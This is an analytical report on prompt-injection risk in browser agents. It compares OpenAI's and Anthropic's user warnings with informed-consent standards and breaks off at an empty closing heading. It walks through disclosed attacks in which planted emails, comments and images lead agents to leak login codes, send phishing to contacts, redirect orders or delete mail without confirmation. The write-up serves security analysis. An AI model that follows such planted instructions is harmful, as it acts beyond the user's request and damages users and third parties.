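# Vendor prompt-injection warnings for browser agents as a basis for user consent

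## How can a web page hijack a browser agent, and what does consent to that risk require?

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts in a browser for a user. The user types a request, such as "find me a cheaper flight" or "answer my email", and the agent opens pages, clicks, types and sometimes makes payments to complete it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Google's Chrome Auto Browse all offer this. A large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, chooses each action.

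Browser agents are vulnerable to prompt injection. A third party plants text or an image in something the agent will read, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. When a prompt injection succeeds, the agent is hijacked, meaning it does something the attacker wants and the user did not ask for. The companies that sell browser agents warn users about this, and many people use the agents anyway. Whether those people have consented to the risk depends on how a hijack works and what consent requires.

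### From request to action

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a pair of earbuds. The agent's software sends the model that request and the page open in the browser, either as a screenshot or as a text outline that gives each button and link a reference number. The model replies with an action, such as a click on button e12. The browser performs the click and a new page loads. The software adds that page to a running record and sends the whole record to the model, which chooses the next action. These steps repeat until the agent has placed the order or needs something from the user.

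Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, express the loop in symbols. The user's task is *x*, the page the agent observes at step *t* is *o*ₜ, and the action it then takes is *a*ₜ. The model chooses *a*ₜ based on the history *h*ₜ = {*x*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ}. The user's request enters that history once, and most of the rest comes from websites. Twenty pages into a task, the request may be one sentence at the top of a long text written mostly by strangers.

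Reputable sites can also carry text written by strangers. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop's page for earbuds. The shop wrote the heading, with the name and price, and a customer wrote the review below it, which contains an order to ignore prior instructions and email a certain address. The last digits of the user's saved card appear further down the page. The model receives an outline of the page in which these are three lines of text, and the customer's line has the same standing as the shop's.

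A person would find that review odd and move on, but a language model has no dependable way to do the same. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model has no separate categories for instructions and data. It takes in a string of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved that with queries that set in advance which part is the command, so the database can never execute what a visitor typed. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives an earlier example, a telephone network that carried its control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch.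 The solution was to move the commands to a separate channel, but a language model has only one.

Developers can reduce the risk by wrapping page text in markers that label it as untrusted and training the model to respect them. But the markers are ordinary tokens, so an attacker can type an imitation of them, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) points out. According to the paper, if only the text and the model's own computation determine what counts as a command, some attacker-written text will have a nonzero probability of passing for a trusted instruction. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves a related result, that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared mathematical space, unless something in the architecture keeps them apart.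 These results rule out a guarantee, but they don't establish how often attacks succeed, and both would hold even for a model that ignored planted text 999,999 times in a million.

Protections outside the model can also help. Zverev and colleagues built a system that hides untrusted text behind placeholders before the model sees it and checks every action against fixed rules. In their tests no attack succeeded, even though they let the attacker dictate the model's output whenever untrusted text had reached it. The agent still completed between 67 and 86 percent of its ordinary tasks, depending on the model. However, website operators would have to label their own pages, element by element. The researchers write that most of the defences now in use are probabilistic, meaning that they make a hijack less likely but do not rule it out.

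### Logged-in accounts and the same-origin policy

An agent that browses without access to any of the user's accounts can still return a wrong answer or open a harmful page, but it gives an attacker little to steal and cannot act in the user's name. Once a user has signed in to a bank or a mail service, the site treats whatever that browser sends as coming from the user, including requests made by an agent working in it. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, an August 2025 post for the browser maker Brave, lists bank accounts, corporate systems, private email and cloud storage as within the agent's reach. David C suggests estimating the worst case by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use.

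Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a script (a small program that a page runs in the browser) from reading data that belongs to a page from another origin. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (http or https), host name and port number, so the http and https versions of one site are different origins. The policy prevents an untrustworthy forum open in one tab from reading the bank balance in another.

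The policy governs scripts, though. It has never stopped a person from copying a figure from one tab and pasting it into another, because the person intends the transfer. An agent moves data the same way, by reading one page and typing into another, so the browser allows it. The agent also keeps what it read at the bank in its history when it moves on to the forum. If it then follows a forum comment that instructs it to post the account number, the data moves between sites as it would through a script, but the policy does not apply. Chaikin and Sahib call the policy "effectively useless" in this situation.

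Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. They had agents handle private information on one mock page, such as a bank's or a pharmacy's, and then do a harmless chore on a second page from a different origin. The second page contained a planted instruction to give the information away. The researchers counted a leak only if exactly the targeted data appeared on the second page. ChatGPT Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs with injections the researchers had written by hand. When the agents visited the same pages without the planted text, the researchers saw no leaks. Runs on mock pages are a poor guide to the leak rate on the open web, but they do show that the old barrier between origins no longer prevents such leaks.

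Fully restoring the barrier between origins would remove much of what makes an agent useful. For example, a user who wants laptop specifications from several retailers collected in one note needs the agent to move data from one origin to another.

### The resignation letter

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attack on the company's own product by an automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI had trained by trial and error to write prompt injections. The attacker could try a draft on a simulation of the browser agent, read the agent's reasoning, revise the draft and try again.

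One of the attacks it found starts with an email to the user. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that the email has instructions below the signature to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user wants an out-of-office reply and gives the agent the job of writing it. The agent opens the planted email, which is the latest unread one, and treats the instructions as authoritative. It never drafts the out-of-office reply. Instead, it writes "I resign" in reply to an unrelated message, according to *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas*, a commentary on the demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs.

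The user asked for one routine thing. The agent read the request and the email, and acted on the email. Before the task, the user could have found the instructions only by opening an unread message in the inbox and reading past the signature. During the task, a user who sat and watched could have seen the agent clicking and typing. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote when Atlas launched that careful watching by the user looked like the main defence; OpenAI's security chief published a fuller account of the safeguards a day later. OpenAI also designs its agents to ask for confirmation before certain actions, including sending an email, but in describing the attack OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent did so. After the task, the user could have found a resignation in the sent mail.

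The attack was a proof of concept, and after a security update the agent caught the planted instructions and asked the user how to proceed. The conditions for such an attack are still common, however. Anthropic's Claude can now send and forward Gmail messages, and Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* describes the same danger there, except that an attacker can hide the text from the user by making it white on white or zero-size. Claude asks before sending unless the user turns that off.

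The user would soon find out about the resignation letter, but other attacks are harder to notice. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang and colleagues attacked shopping agents and found that attacks aimed at the user succeeded in roughly half of all runs while leaving the user's own task largely intact. They call this "stealthy parasitism". For example, a buyer might receive the earbuds they ordered without knowing that the agent had also sent their home address to somebody else.

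### A risk with somebody behind it

Hijacking is an adversarial risk, meaning that its size depends on what a hostile person chooses to do and not just on chance. Attackers study the agent, and the chance of a hijack depends on whom they target, how much effort the target seems worth and what they learned from the last failed attempt. OpenAI's automated attacker simulates such a person. Defences that look for known phrases do badly against such an attacker because, as David C notes, there are infinitely many ways to reword an attack. A clean record is also hard to interpret, since a quiet month may mean that the defences are good or that nobody has tried very hard yet.

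OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and compares prompt injection to scams on people, which no one has fully eliminated. The Decoder calls the comparison misleading. Training can help people resist scams that exploit their inattention or trust, but training users cannot fix the weakness in the model that an injection exploits. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* draws a similar contrast between content that tries to persuade a person to act and content that commands an agent already able to act. The Decoder is right that the weakness is in the model, but OpenAI's comparison still holds for the narrower point that the attacks will keep changing.

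### What informed consent requires

Medicine has the most developed account of consent to risk. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995), an encyclopedia entry by two of the field's founders, defines it as an autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. Going along with a proposal or hearing about it is not enough. Yet in a 1982 survey of American physicians cited in the entry, only 26 percent connected "informed consent" with the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seem to have thought of it as the doctor's explanation.

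Beauchamp and Faden distinguish this from a second, institutional sense of the term, in which an approval counts because it follows an institution's rules. A signature on the right form can be valid consent in this second sense even if the signer understood nothing, and a click on "accept" could have the same status.

The medical standard of informed consent may be too demanding for software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* observes that most commercial transactions carry no legal duty to disclose everything relevant and check that the buyer has understood it. But it also ties the need for robust consent to how risky an intervention is and how much it affects a person's life. Unlike most purchases, a browser agent can have the power to empty a bank account. The medical conditions for consent are also the clearest available. The four that matter here are disclosure,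 understanding, voluntariness and an authorisation with a definite scope. Each is harder to meet when the risk depends on an attacker and the user can't observe it.

Disclosure means telling people the material risks, which Beauchamp and Faden define as those a reasonable patient needs to understand to decide among the alternatives. A vendor can disclose how bad a hijack could be, because that depends on what the agent can do. But the likelihood of a hijack depends on decisions attackers have yet to make, and the vendor can't describe attacks that don't exist yet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ethicists accept consent to a medical treatment with unknown side effects, provided they are unknown only because the research is at an early stage. This allowance less clearly covers a risk that further research may never determine because attackers respond to the research.

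As *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* puts it, a person must also understand what she is authorising. Philosophers disagree about how much this requires, and some hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, even if the person does not take it. Users of browser agents learn little about the risk from experience, because the planted text may be invisible and the task may finish normally. After fifty smooth sessions, a user cannot tell whether the agent was hijacked in any of them. The Stanford entry discusses a close parallel in research on anonymised health records, where the main danger is a data security breach. It suggests that few patients can judge that danger reliably, so asking for their consent may protect them poorly, and they may need legal and technical safeguards instead.

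Voluntary consent must be free of coercion and of influence that engineers the outcome. Nobody threatens people into using a browser agent, so this condition looks easy to meet at the start of a task. It is harder to meet during the task. A patient can withdraw consent partway through a treatment, but a user who can't see a hijack doesn't know to stop it. Confirmation requests are meant to give the user a chance to do so, but Zenity Labs raises the possibility that an attacker could engineer the user's approval by shaping the request itself, so that the user approves something harmless-looking while the agent does something else.

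The remaining issue is what the consent covers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person always consents to another's action "under a certain description". In OpenAI's demonstration, the description was drafting an out-of-office reply, which does not cover a resignation. A vendor might propose a wider description, such as running an agent in the user's accounts that outsiders may sometimes take over. That would cover the resignation, but also nearly anything else an attacker could think of. Bioethicists usually disapprove of such carte blanche consent, even when it is given to a doctor, who has a duty to act in the patient's interest. A hijacker has no such duty, and the user has never dealt with them.

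## What have vendors told users about the risk?

If users have accepted the risk of a hijack, they accepted it as the vendor described it to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described it many times in launch posts, help pages and technical reports, and OpenAI has also done so on X and on settings screens in its products. Where a description appears matters almost as much as its wording, because a settings screen reaches the person who is about to change the setting, while a launch post mostly reaches people who follow the company's news. Perplexity, Google and Microsoft also sell browser agents, and their wording can't be inferred from OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

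### Operator and ChatGPT agent

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that worked in its own remote browser, to American subscribers on its Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) mentions prompt injection in a list of defences, where it says that Operator "is designed to detect and ignore prompt injections". It adds that "no system is flawless" but doesn't tell users what could happen if this defence failed, and its limitations section discusses trouble with slideshows and calendars. A reader could easily have thought that OpenAI had already handled prompt injection.

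OpenAI was more forthcoming in Operator's system card, a technical report on the product's safety testing, though few people read a system card before trying a new product. Outside testers tried prompt injections and other attacks and found "key vulnerabilities", which led OpenAI to add protections. Because the testers had to avoid causing real harm, OpenAI cautioned that their findings might not capture the worst that could happen.

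In July 2025 OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent and spoke about the risk much more openly. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT Agent shows that there’s a whole new world*, Casey Chu, who had led safety work on Operator, used the launch presentation to describe a malicious website that asks the agent to enter the user's credit card details because this will help with the task. He said the agent, which OpenAI has trained to be helpful, might decide that this is a good idea.

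OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he would describe ChatGPT agent to his own family as "cutting edge and experimental". PC Gamer quoted him as saying that he would not yet use it for high-stakes tasks or with a lot of personal information. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* reported that he also said OpenAI had built many safeguards and warnings into the agent but could not predict every risk. The warning was frank, but subscribers who didn't follow Altman or the technology press could have missed it.

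OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives the company's clearest example of how an ordinary task goes wrong. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check their calendar and recent emails. While searching, the agent finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a hostile website. OpenAI lists its safeguards and writes that they "don't eliminate all risks". It advises users to turn off apps the task doesn't need, avoid sensitive logins and stop the task if anything looks suspicious.

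### The launch of Atlas

OpenAI launched the Atlas browser on October 21, 2025. Its agent worked in the browser where the user was already signed in, whereas the earlier agents had used a remote browser. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) invites people to import their saved passwords and browsing history and suggests having the agent order groceries or read through a team's old documents. The warning comes near the end, after a list of safeguards. OpenAI writes that agents are "susceptible to hidden malicious instructions" in web pages and emails, which could lead to theft of data from sites where the user is logged in or to actions the user didn't intend.

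OpenAI also told readers that its safeguards "will not stop every attack". It asked them to weigh the tradeoffs when deciding what information to give the agent, to consider using it while logged out, and to monitor what it does. The post covers the cause of the danger, two kinds of harm and the limits of the defences, which is much more than OpenAI told Operator's users in January.

The post never uses the term "prompt injection", though, so readers who wanted to learn more would not have known what to search for. For further detail, OpenAI referred them to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which it had published three months earlier for the agent with the remote browser. As of June 2026, OpenAI's help page for Atlas's agent mode, *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, didn't use the term either. The closest it comes to a warning is its explanation of logged-out mode,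 which OpenAI says reduces the risk of attackers breaking its safeguards to reach the user's data or act in the user's name.

The day after the launch, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, supplied much of the missing detail in a long post on X. Willison (2025) quotes most of it in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Stuckey called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected adversaries to put significant time and resources into attacking the agent. They might try to bias its advice while the user shops or, more seriously, get it to leak private email or login credentials. He recommended using the agent in logged-in accounts only for narrowly defined tasks on very trusted sites.

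Stuckey's post is consistent with the launch post, but the two would leave a reader with different impressions. The launch post's description of safeguards that miss some attacks could apply to almost any security product, including a spam filter. A person deciding whether to let an agent into their mailbox would probably want to know whether the risk is of that ordinary kind or, as Stuckey's post describes it, an unsolved problem. People who downloaded Atlas on the first day did so before Stuckey posted.

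Willison welcomed the admission. He also liked OpenAI's plan to detect new attacks across all its users and block them quickly, but pointed out that it doesn't protect users who encounter a new attack before OpenAI notices it. OpenAI's warnings imply that some users will be in that position, but don't state it.

### From "unsolved" to "unlikely to ever be fully solved"

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), published on November 7, explains the subject to general readers with two examples. In the first, a user asks an AI to research apartments, and text planted in a listing gets it to recommend that apartment regardless of the user's preferences. In the second, a user asks an agent to answer overnight emails, and one of them gets it to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker.

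The post also contains the closest OpenAI came in these warnings to stating how likely an attack is. The company wrote that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers", though it expected them to work at it. This is useful to know, but it describes how common attacks were in November 2025, without giving a number, and helps little if someone is using an agent a year later. OpenAI added that the risk grows as AI systems get more sensitive data, more initiative and longer tasks.

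The most quoted sentence appeared on December 22, in the post that describes the resignation letter. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The sentence comes late in the post, in a passage on the outlook, but it reached a wider audience through news coverage, including Fortune (2025) the next day. OpenAI also listed things a hijacked agent could hypothetically do, including forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting files in the cloud.

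A user who reads that prompt injection is unsolved may reasonably wait a few months for the vendor to fix it. But if the vendor says it doubts the problem will ever be fully solved, the user has to decide whether to use the product with the flaw, now or later.

### The Elevated Risk label

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for certain features of ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding assistant Codex. The label consists of those two words and an icon of an exclamation mark inside a shield. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that some network-connected features carry risks that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". OpenAI wrote that it had already been giving guidance inside its products and wanted users to get the same guidance wherever they encountered such a feature.

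The post's example is the Codex settings screen where a developer gives Codex internet access. The label appears next to the switch, with an explanation of what changes, what risks this may bring and when such access is appropriate. For consent, this is the best place OpenAI has put a warning, because the user reads it while deciding and can leave the switch off.

OpenAI explains the label more fully for some browser-agent features than for others. Its documentation page *Codex Chrome extension* describes an extension that lets Codex work in the user's own Chrome, on sites such as Gmail and Salesforce where the user is signed in. In June 2026, two items on that page had the label, a setting that stops Codex from asking before it uses a website and access to the browser history. OpenAI explained that malicious page content could increase the risk of Codex copying the history somewhere unintended,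 but for the setting it explained only that Codex would no longer ask.

The extension as a whole had no label on that page, only advice to treat page content as "untrusted context". An instruction planted in a Gmail message can still reach Codex when both labelled settings are off. Users who had learned to look for the label might conclude that anything without it is safe from this kind of attack.

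By September 2026, OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* included a note that the February post lacks. OpenAI offers labelled features on an "optional and early access basis", without the standard representations and warranties (contractual promises) it makes for its generally available services. The label, which OpenAI had presented as information for users, therefore also marks features that come with fewer contractual promises. OpenAI says users should turn these features on only if they "understand and are comfortable with the additional risks".

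OpenAI has also softened its commitment to remove the label. In February it wrote that it "will remove" the label once it determines that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". On the help page, it writes that it "may remove" the label once the risks are "reasonably mitigated for users". Neither version sets a test or a numerical threshold, or names an outside judge, so the decision is OpenAI's. If prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, OpenAI could remove the label while attackers can still sometimes hijack the feature. Removing it would mean that OpenAI considers the remaining risk acceptable.

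### What OpenAI says now that Atlas has gone

None of the three OpenAI products that carried the 2025 warnings still exists under its own name. Operator became ChatGPT agent, which is no longer available. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told users to move because a discontinued browser might stop receiving security updates, but it did not mention prompt injection. The agent features moved to ChatGPT and Codex, where the warnings are mostly shorter and vaguer than the ones they replaced.

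In July 2026, OpenAI's help page *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* told users to "treat website content as untrusted", keep the task specific and stop if ChatGPT opens the wrong account or page. This is sound advice, but OpenAI doesn't explain the reason for it, so a reader who has never heard of prompt injection could take it as a reminder that websites contain mistakes. OpenAI's walkthrough for new users, *Using your computer and browser*, showed in August 2026 how to let ChatGPT fill in forms on sites where the user is already signed in and how to manage which sites it may use, but it had no warning about prompt injection.

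In the same app, ChatGPT automatically finds any tools that a supported web page offers to AI agents through WebMCP, a proposed web standard. Users can turn this off in the browser's permission settings.

The cloud browser shows the change most clearly. It runs on a remote computer as part of ChatGPT Work, where OpenAI now sends former users of ChatGPT agent. In July 2026 OpenAI told users to keep its tasks to public websites that need no sign-in or payment, which left an attacker with little to take. On August 25 the company added sign-in. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* noted that OpenAI's documentation had said the opposite shortly before, and that the browser now kept users logged in, which is what makes prompt injection dangerous.

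By November, OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggested tasks such as signing in to a utility account or updating records in accounting software. A task can keep running after the user has closed the computer. In a two-sentence warning within the advice on safe use, OpenAI says that it tests for "risks such as prompt injection, phishing, and unintended actions", that its safeguards don't eliminate every risk, and that users should review sensitive steps and important results. OpenAI doesn't explain there what prompt injection is or how it could harm the user, although it explained both on the old page for ChatGPT agent.

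These pages may be brief because OpenAI relies more on permission prompts in the product. By default, the cloud browser asks for permission before it visits a new website, and OpenAI marks the setting that allows every website as not recommended. OpenAI may also think its defences have improved enough to say less. It gives no reason on the pages.

Users who look for more information can find OpenAI's standing safety page, *Understanding prompt injections*, which explains the problem well. But in November 2026 the page still recommended logged-out mode in Atlas and mentioned Watch Mode in ChatGPT agent, although people could no longer use either product.

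### Anthropic and Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's warnings were blunter from the start. On August 26, 2025, it announced Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its Claude models act in the user's browser. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* says that prompt injection can cause AIs to "delete files, steal data, or make financial transactions" and adds, "This isn't speculation". It describes a test in which Claude opened an email that appeared to come from the user's employer and asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene". Claude deleted them without checking with the user.

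Anthropic also reported that the attack success rate (the share of test attacks that worked) was 23.6 percent without its new protections and 11.2 percent with them. It presented the second figure as an improvement on computer use, its older feature for letting Claude see and operate a screen, so users of that feature could also learn from the post that it had done worse in testing. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) wrote that he expected the whole idea of such an extension to be "fatally flawed", but he gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of its post to the security risks.

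Anthropic wanted to fix some vulnerabilities before releasing the extension to everyone, so it first admitted 1,000 subscribers from a waitlist. It used the warning to help select them, asking for "trusted testers" who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

Anthropic later opened the extension to all subscribers on the Max plan. It cited improvements in Claude's resistance to attack, but still called prompt injection one of the most significant security challenges for browser agents. It said browsing makes the danger worse because every page, embedded document and advertisement might contain an attack, and because an agent in a browser can do many different things that an attacker could use.

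The extension, now called Claude in Chrome, is available on every paid plan. As of November 2026, Anthropic's safety page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, calls prompt injection the biggest risk facing such tools. It gives the example of a to-do list or email containing invisible instructions for Claude to retrieve the user's bank statements and share them in a document. Anthropic writes that "the risk is not zero" and that new attacks may get past its evaluations.

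Anthropic also tells users that attacks succeeded less than 0.08 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 in an internal test that combines attack techniques known to work. Of the two companies, only Anthropic puts any number in its warnings to users, although users can't tell from a test result how likely they are to be hijacked.

On the page, Anthropic "strongly" advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, process medical information, handle legal documents or open work accounts with sensitive company data. It also recommends avoiding sites with content from unknown users. A user who followed all of this advice would give up much of what the extension is for. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's own staff were using early versions to draft email responses and handle expense reports.

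Some of this advice replaces limits that the software used to enforce. During the pilot, Anthropic blocked Claude from financial sites. Now Claude asks for permission to open them, and the safety page advises users not to manage their money with it. Pilot users also had to choose an experimental option to let Claude work without the usual approvals. On the Max, Ultra and Team plans, the extension's side panel now starts in "Automatically approve" mode, in which Claude screens its own actions and stops only when something looks unsafe. Anthropic can cite a much lower attack rate to justify loosening both restrictions, but a user who skips the safety page has fewer fixed limits than the pilot users had.

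The page is also inconsistent about sensitive data. In one list, Anthropic writes that Claude asks for confirmation before entering it, and in another that Claude is prohibited from entering it. A user therefore can't tell from the page whether the agent could type their card number into a hostile form.

### Where the warnings appear

People can use a browser agent without reading its launch post or help page. OpenAI says it also explains risks inside the product, for example when a user connects another app to ChatGPT. It says it then tells the user what data ChatGPT may access and what could go wrong, such as a site trying to steal that data, and links to safety advice. A "no" in the table's third column therefore applies only to the warning listed, and the product may show the user another on its opening screens.

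| Warning | Where it appears | Must a user pass it to start? | Concrete harms | Likelihood | What the vendor asks of the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Operator, January 2025 | Launch post | No | None from prompt injection | None | Nothing specific to prompt injection |
| PC Gamer, quoting Altman on ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | X | No | None in the quoted passage | None | Avoid high-stakes uses and a lot of personal information |
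| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Help page | No | Theft of a password reset code | None | Limit apps and logins, monitor the agent, stop if suspicious |
| OpenAI, Atlas, October 2025 | Launch post | No | Stolen data, unintended actions | None; some attacks will succeed | Weigh the tradeoffs, consider logged-out mode, monitor the agent |
| Willison, quoting Stuckey on Atlas, October 2025 | X | No | Biased shopping advice, leaked emails and credentials | None; "unsolved" | Use logged-in accounts only for narrow tasks on trusted sites |
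| OpenAI, November 2025 | Blog post | No | Bad apartment recommendation, leaked bank statements | No figure; attackers not yet using it widely | Limit access, check confirmations, give specific instructions |
| OpenAI, Atlas, December 2025 | Blog post | No | Forwarded email, money sent, files deleted | None; unlikely ever to be fully solved | Much the same as in November |
| OpenAI, Elevated Risk label, since February 2026 | Settings screens and help page | When turning on a labelled setting | Varies by feature | None | Turn the feature on only if comfortable with the risk |
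| OpenAI, built-in browser, July 2026 | Help page | No | None | None | Treat website content as untrusted |
| OpenAI, cloud browser, November 2026 | Help page | No | None from prompt injection | None | Review sensitive steps and important results |
| Anthropic, Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Launch post | No | Deleted files, stolen data, financial transactions | Attack rates from tests | Start with trusted sites, avoid sensitive ones |
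| Anthropic, Claude in Chrome, November 2026 | Help page | No | Leaked bank statements | Attack rate from a test | Avoid sensitive accounts, watch for odd behaviour, stop and report it |

### The reasons vendors give for warning

In November 2025, under the heading "Let users decide", OpenAI wrote that it educates people about risky features "so users can make informed decisions". OpenAI went further in the February post, where it wrote that some users "may be comfortable taking on these risks" and that it is important that they can decide whether and how to use the features, especially with private data. This is close to the language of informed consent, since the company supplies the information and the user takes on the risk.

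A second purpose of the warnings is public education. Stuckey compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and wanted everyone to understand responsible usage so that they could benefit from the technology safely. Willison doubted the precedent because he didn't think the average computer user ever learned to avoid viruses. A warning meant to educate could make people more careful without their having agreed to anything.

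Anthropic gave a different reason for its pilot, which was that its internal tests could not reproduce all the ways people browse. It wanted to see which protections worked in real use and to collect real examples of unsafe behaviour. Altman had written something similar about ChatGPT agent a month before, when he advised against high-stakes uses until OpenAI had been able to "study and improve it in the wild". Early customers were also helping to find out how dangerous the product was. Anthropic told its testers this and asked for volunteers who would suffer little harm if something went wrong.

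The current safety page is more practical and is meant to help people use the extension safely. In a section headed "Your responsibility", Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for all browser actions Claude performs "on your behalf", including messages, purchases and any data it accesses or modifies. Anthropic doesn't say whether this covers actions caused by a hijack. If Claude sends an email because of a planted instruction, the email goes out from the user's account under the user's name, but it is hard to see how Claude sent it on the user's behalf.

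## What have disclosed attacks on these products shown?

Most of the examples in the vendors' warnings are hypothetical. Since July 2025, outside security researchers have produced real ones by attacking the products in controlled tests, reporting the results to the vendors and later publishing them. These proofs of concept show what could happen to a user but not how often it does, and researchers seldom publish failed attempts. They can still be used to check whether someone who had read a vendor's warning would have expected each attack.

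### Ordinary requests

Chaikin and Sahib tested Comet, Perplexity's browser, on a Reddit page. One comment used a spoiler tag, which hides text until the reader clicks on it, to conceal instructions for the agent. When the user pressed Comet's button to summarise the page, the agent looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page, requested a one-time login code, and read the code in Gmail, where the user was already signed in. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment, so whoever had planted the instructions could take over the user's Perplexity account.

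The user only had to press that button. Someone watching closely might have wondered why the agent opened their inbox to summarize a Reddit page, but the agent didn't need another click to finish the attack.

OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent describes almost the same attack, in which a malicious comment leads the agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail. Anyone who read that page would have known that a browser agent could do this, but OpenAI wrote it for its own customers, and Comet users had little reason to look there.

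Brave reported the weakness to Perplexity on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix within two days. Brave retested the next day and found the fix incomplete. By August 13 the attack no longer seemed to work, and Brave published its post on August 20. Further testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again and added a note to the post. People who read the post on the first day could easily have thought the danger was over. A test showing that one version of a prompt injection has stopped working is little evidence that untested versions will fail too.

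Brave, which makes a rival browser and was developing its own agent at the time, had a commercial reason to look for faults in Comet and describe them vividly. But Perplexity acknowledged this fault and changed its software in response, so Brave's report isn't the only evidence for it.

Two months later, the same researchers, Chaikin and Sahib, published a second set of attacks in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. The researchers planted instructions in an image, using text too faint for a person to notice, and Comet extracted and followed them. A user could have inspected the page carefully before asking and still missed them.

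The researchers attacked Fellou, a smaller AI browser, with instructions visible on a web page. The user only had to ask the agent to open the page. Fellou then sent the page's text to its model, and the instructions in that text overrode the user's request.

Brave told Perplexity about the screenshot attack 20 days before publishing and told Fellou about the other attack 62 days before. Its timeline lists no fix by either company. Brave also withheld details of a weakness in another browser, Opera Neon, at Opera's request. It published the post on October 21, 2025, the day OpenAI launched Atlas. Brave called agentic browsing "inherently dangerous" until the whole category became safer, while OpenAI's launch post was much milder.

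Atlas and Claude in Chrome later turned out to have similar weaknesses, although their vendors had repeatedly warned users. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes research that Zenity Labs published in August 2026 under the name PleaseFix. In one demonstration, a user asks Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter from a post on X. A planted comment diverts the agent to a hostile page. The agent then opens WhatsApp, reads the user's contact list and sends everyone on it a phishing message. Those contacts may never have seen OpenAI's warnings or accepted the risk.

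In another demonstration, Atlas filled a cart on Amazon and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Restrictions stopped the agent from pressing the final purchase button, but they did not prevent the purchase, because the agent got Amazon's own AI assistant to place the order.

The attack on Claude starts when the user asks for a summary of their latest emails. One email contains invisible instructions that lead Claude to run the attacker's code. The code copies the contents of the inbox to the attacker's server and can share every file in the user's Google Drive. It does this silently, so the user has little chance of noticing.

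Anthropic's safety page gives a very similar example, an email with invisible instructions for Claude to share the user's bank statements, so its readers would have known that this type of attack was possible. Until August, they had no way of knowing that Zenity had reported working versions to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026. Zenity also reported the Atlas attacks to OpenAI in January.

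OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's report, and Anthropic classified the findings as "informative", a label companies generally use for reports that don't call for a fix. SecurityWeek reports that both products remained unpatched when Zenity published, and that the Atlas attack has no easy patch because it relies on the agent's main ability, reading web content and acting on it across the user's accounts. Other vendors' products are also affected. Notebookcheck reports that Zenity first demonstrated the flaw on Comet in March 2026, and CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* adds Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft Edge.

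Anthropic may have meant that successful injections are a known limitation that its warnings already cover. That reading would be consistent with what it has told users. It would also mean that once a vendor has issued a general warning, a new working attack no longer counts as a defect the vendor has to fix.

### A game that rewarded wrong answers

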